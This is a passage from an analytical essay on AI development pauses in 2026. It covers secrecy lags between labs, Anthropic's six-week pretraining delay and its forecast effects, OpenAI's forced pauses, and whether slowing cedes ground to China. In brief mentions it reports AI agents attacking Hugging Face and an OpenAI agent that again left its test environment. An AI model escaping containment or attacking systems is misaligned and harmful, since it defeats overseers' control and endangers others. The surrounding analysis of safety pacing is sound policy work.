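|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold (budgets rise again) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 8.4-fold (budgets stay flat) | 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 2-fold (algorithms have slowed too) | 7 | 27 | 40 | 40 |

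Against a rival with equal compute, secrecy matters most when growth is slow. At 30-fold growth, the rival matches the leader's first new model after eight months even if the secret holds, although the leader would still reach each later level eight months earlier. At twofold growth, the same secret gives the leader a lead of more than two years. In the slowest case, a rival with a tenth of the chips needs over three years whether it learns the method early or late, because its shortage of chips delays it longer than the secret does.

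At a true ceiling, rivals could not pass the leader's old level by improving the old method, so an equal rival would wait either seven or 27 months regardless of the rate of growth. In this case, a well-kept secret would do the most to prevent a crowded race, but one company could also be alone with a dangerous capability for the longest time.

A four-month lag has more evidence behind it than a two-year one, since DeepSeek took about four months to catch up on reasoning. Leading labs have since become better at hiding their work. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic's early figures suggest a 90–99% cut in the data distillers collect. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. But a customer who uses a model for programming still sees every file it edits and every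 test it runs, and rivals can train on those. A method that mainly improved programming would therefore probably leak sooner than one that mainly improved, say, mathematical reasoning.

### The pauses of 2026

Lifting a deliberate pause should give more warning than the other ways a stall could end, because someone has to decide to do it. The same developers would resume work with methods they already have, so there would be no wait for a new discovery to be made or to spread. The only newcomers would be followers that caught up during the pause.

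In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models, though he did not propose halting training. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

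OpenAI had less choice about its pauses. In late September it paused training of its latest models after an agent had again left its test environment. Parrack thinks that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it avoided such accidents. That is plausible for a company that has had repeated accidents, but nobody has tested it.

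Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei calls this delay very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for everyone.

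Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran these measures through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company starts its run later with better methods. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays were about two months and three and a half to five months. These figures come from one model with wide uncertainty, but their order seems right. A pause that lets research continue delays the frontier by much less than the length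 of the pause, and it leaves the leader with a stock of untried improvements.

Outsiders can't easily tell when such a pause begins or ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that both the original date and the new one come only from Anthropic's own documents. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies have not given them the full access they promised.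 Unless that changes, outsiders will have only the company's announcements to warn them that a pause is ending.

### Does a pause hand the lead to others?

Some of the people who are slowing down also make the best-known objection to pausing. Amodei calls an outright pause "infeasible and undesirable", first of all because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. It makes a similar point about itself in a report summarized by Fudan University, arguing that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing didn't welcome the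 idea either, and the Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei proposes slowing AI development while holding China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

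Parrack thinks the United States can slow its research without falling behind because its real advantage is in compute, where it leads China by about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. Those figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the American laboratory could match its rival with under a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He also argues that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight, and that a slower pace gives companies time to protect their weights. His case would weaken if China pooled its compute while American companies stayed separate, or if export controls failed, and he discusses both.

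ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the followers. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, data and methods. When the leaders slow down, the followers have less to learn from. If American companies held each new model back for six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material, and the gap might hardly change. Caps on compute would shorten the lead, though by less than one might expect. At the growth rate implied by the 13-month estimate, halving the leaders' compute would cut a 16-fold compute advantage to 8-fold and the lead from 13 months to just under 10.

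Both answers work better for slowing than for stopping. A follower can keep learning from the leaders' last released models until it matches them, so at its present pace it would reach a frozen frontier in about seven months. After that it would have to advance on its own, probably much more slowly. Mowshowitz is less worried than Amodei for a related reason. He thinks the American lead is large and doubts that China would push the frontier far alone.

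In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He doesn't think Amodei has shown how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. This is a reasonable objection if the lead is only a few months. It is less convincing if AI can soon do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about whether it would.

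Lifland accepts that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead over China could cover. He therefore wants the United States to pause its research now to show that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. How slowly they could go depends on how far China lags behind, which nobody measures well. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lag just to account for unreleased American models.
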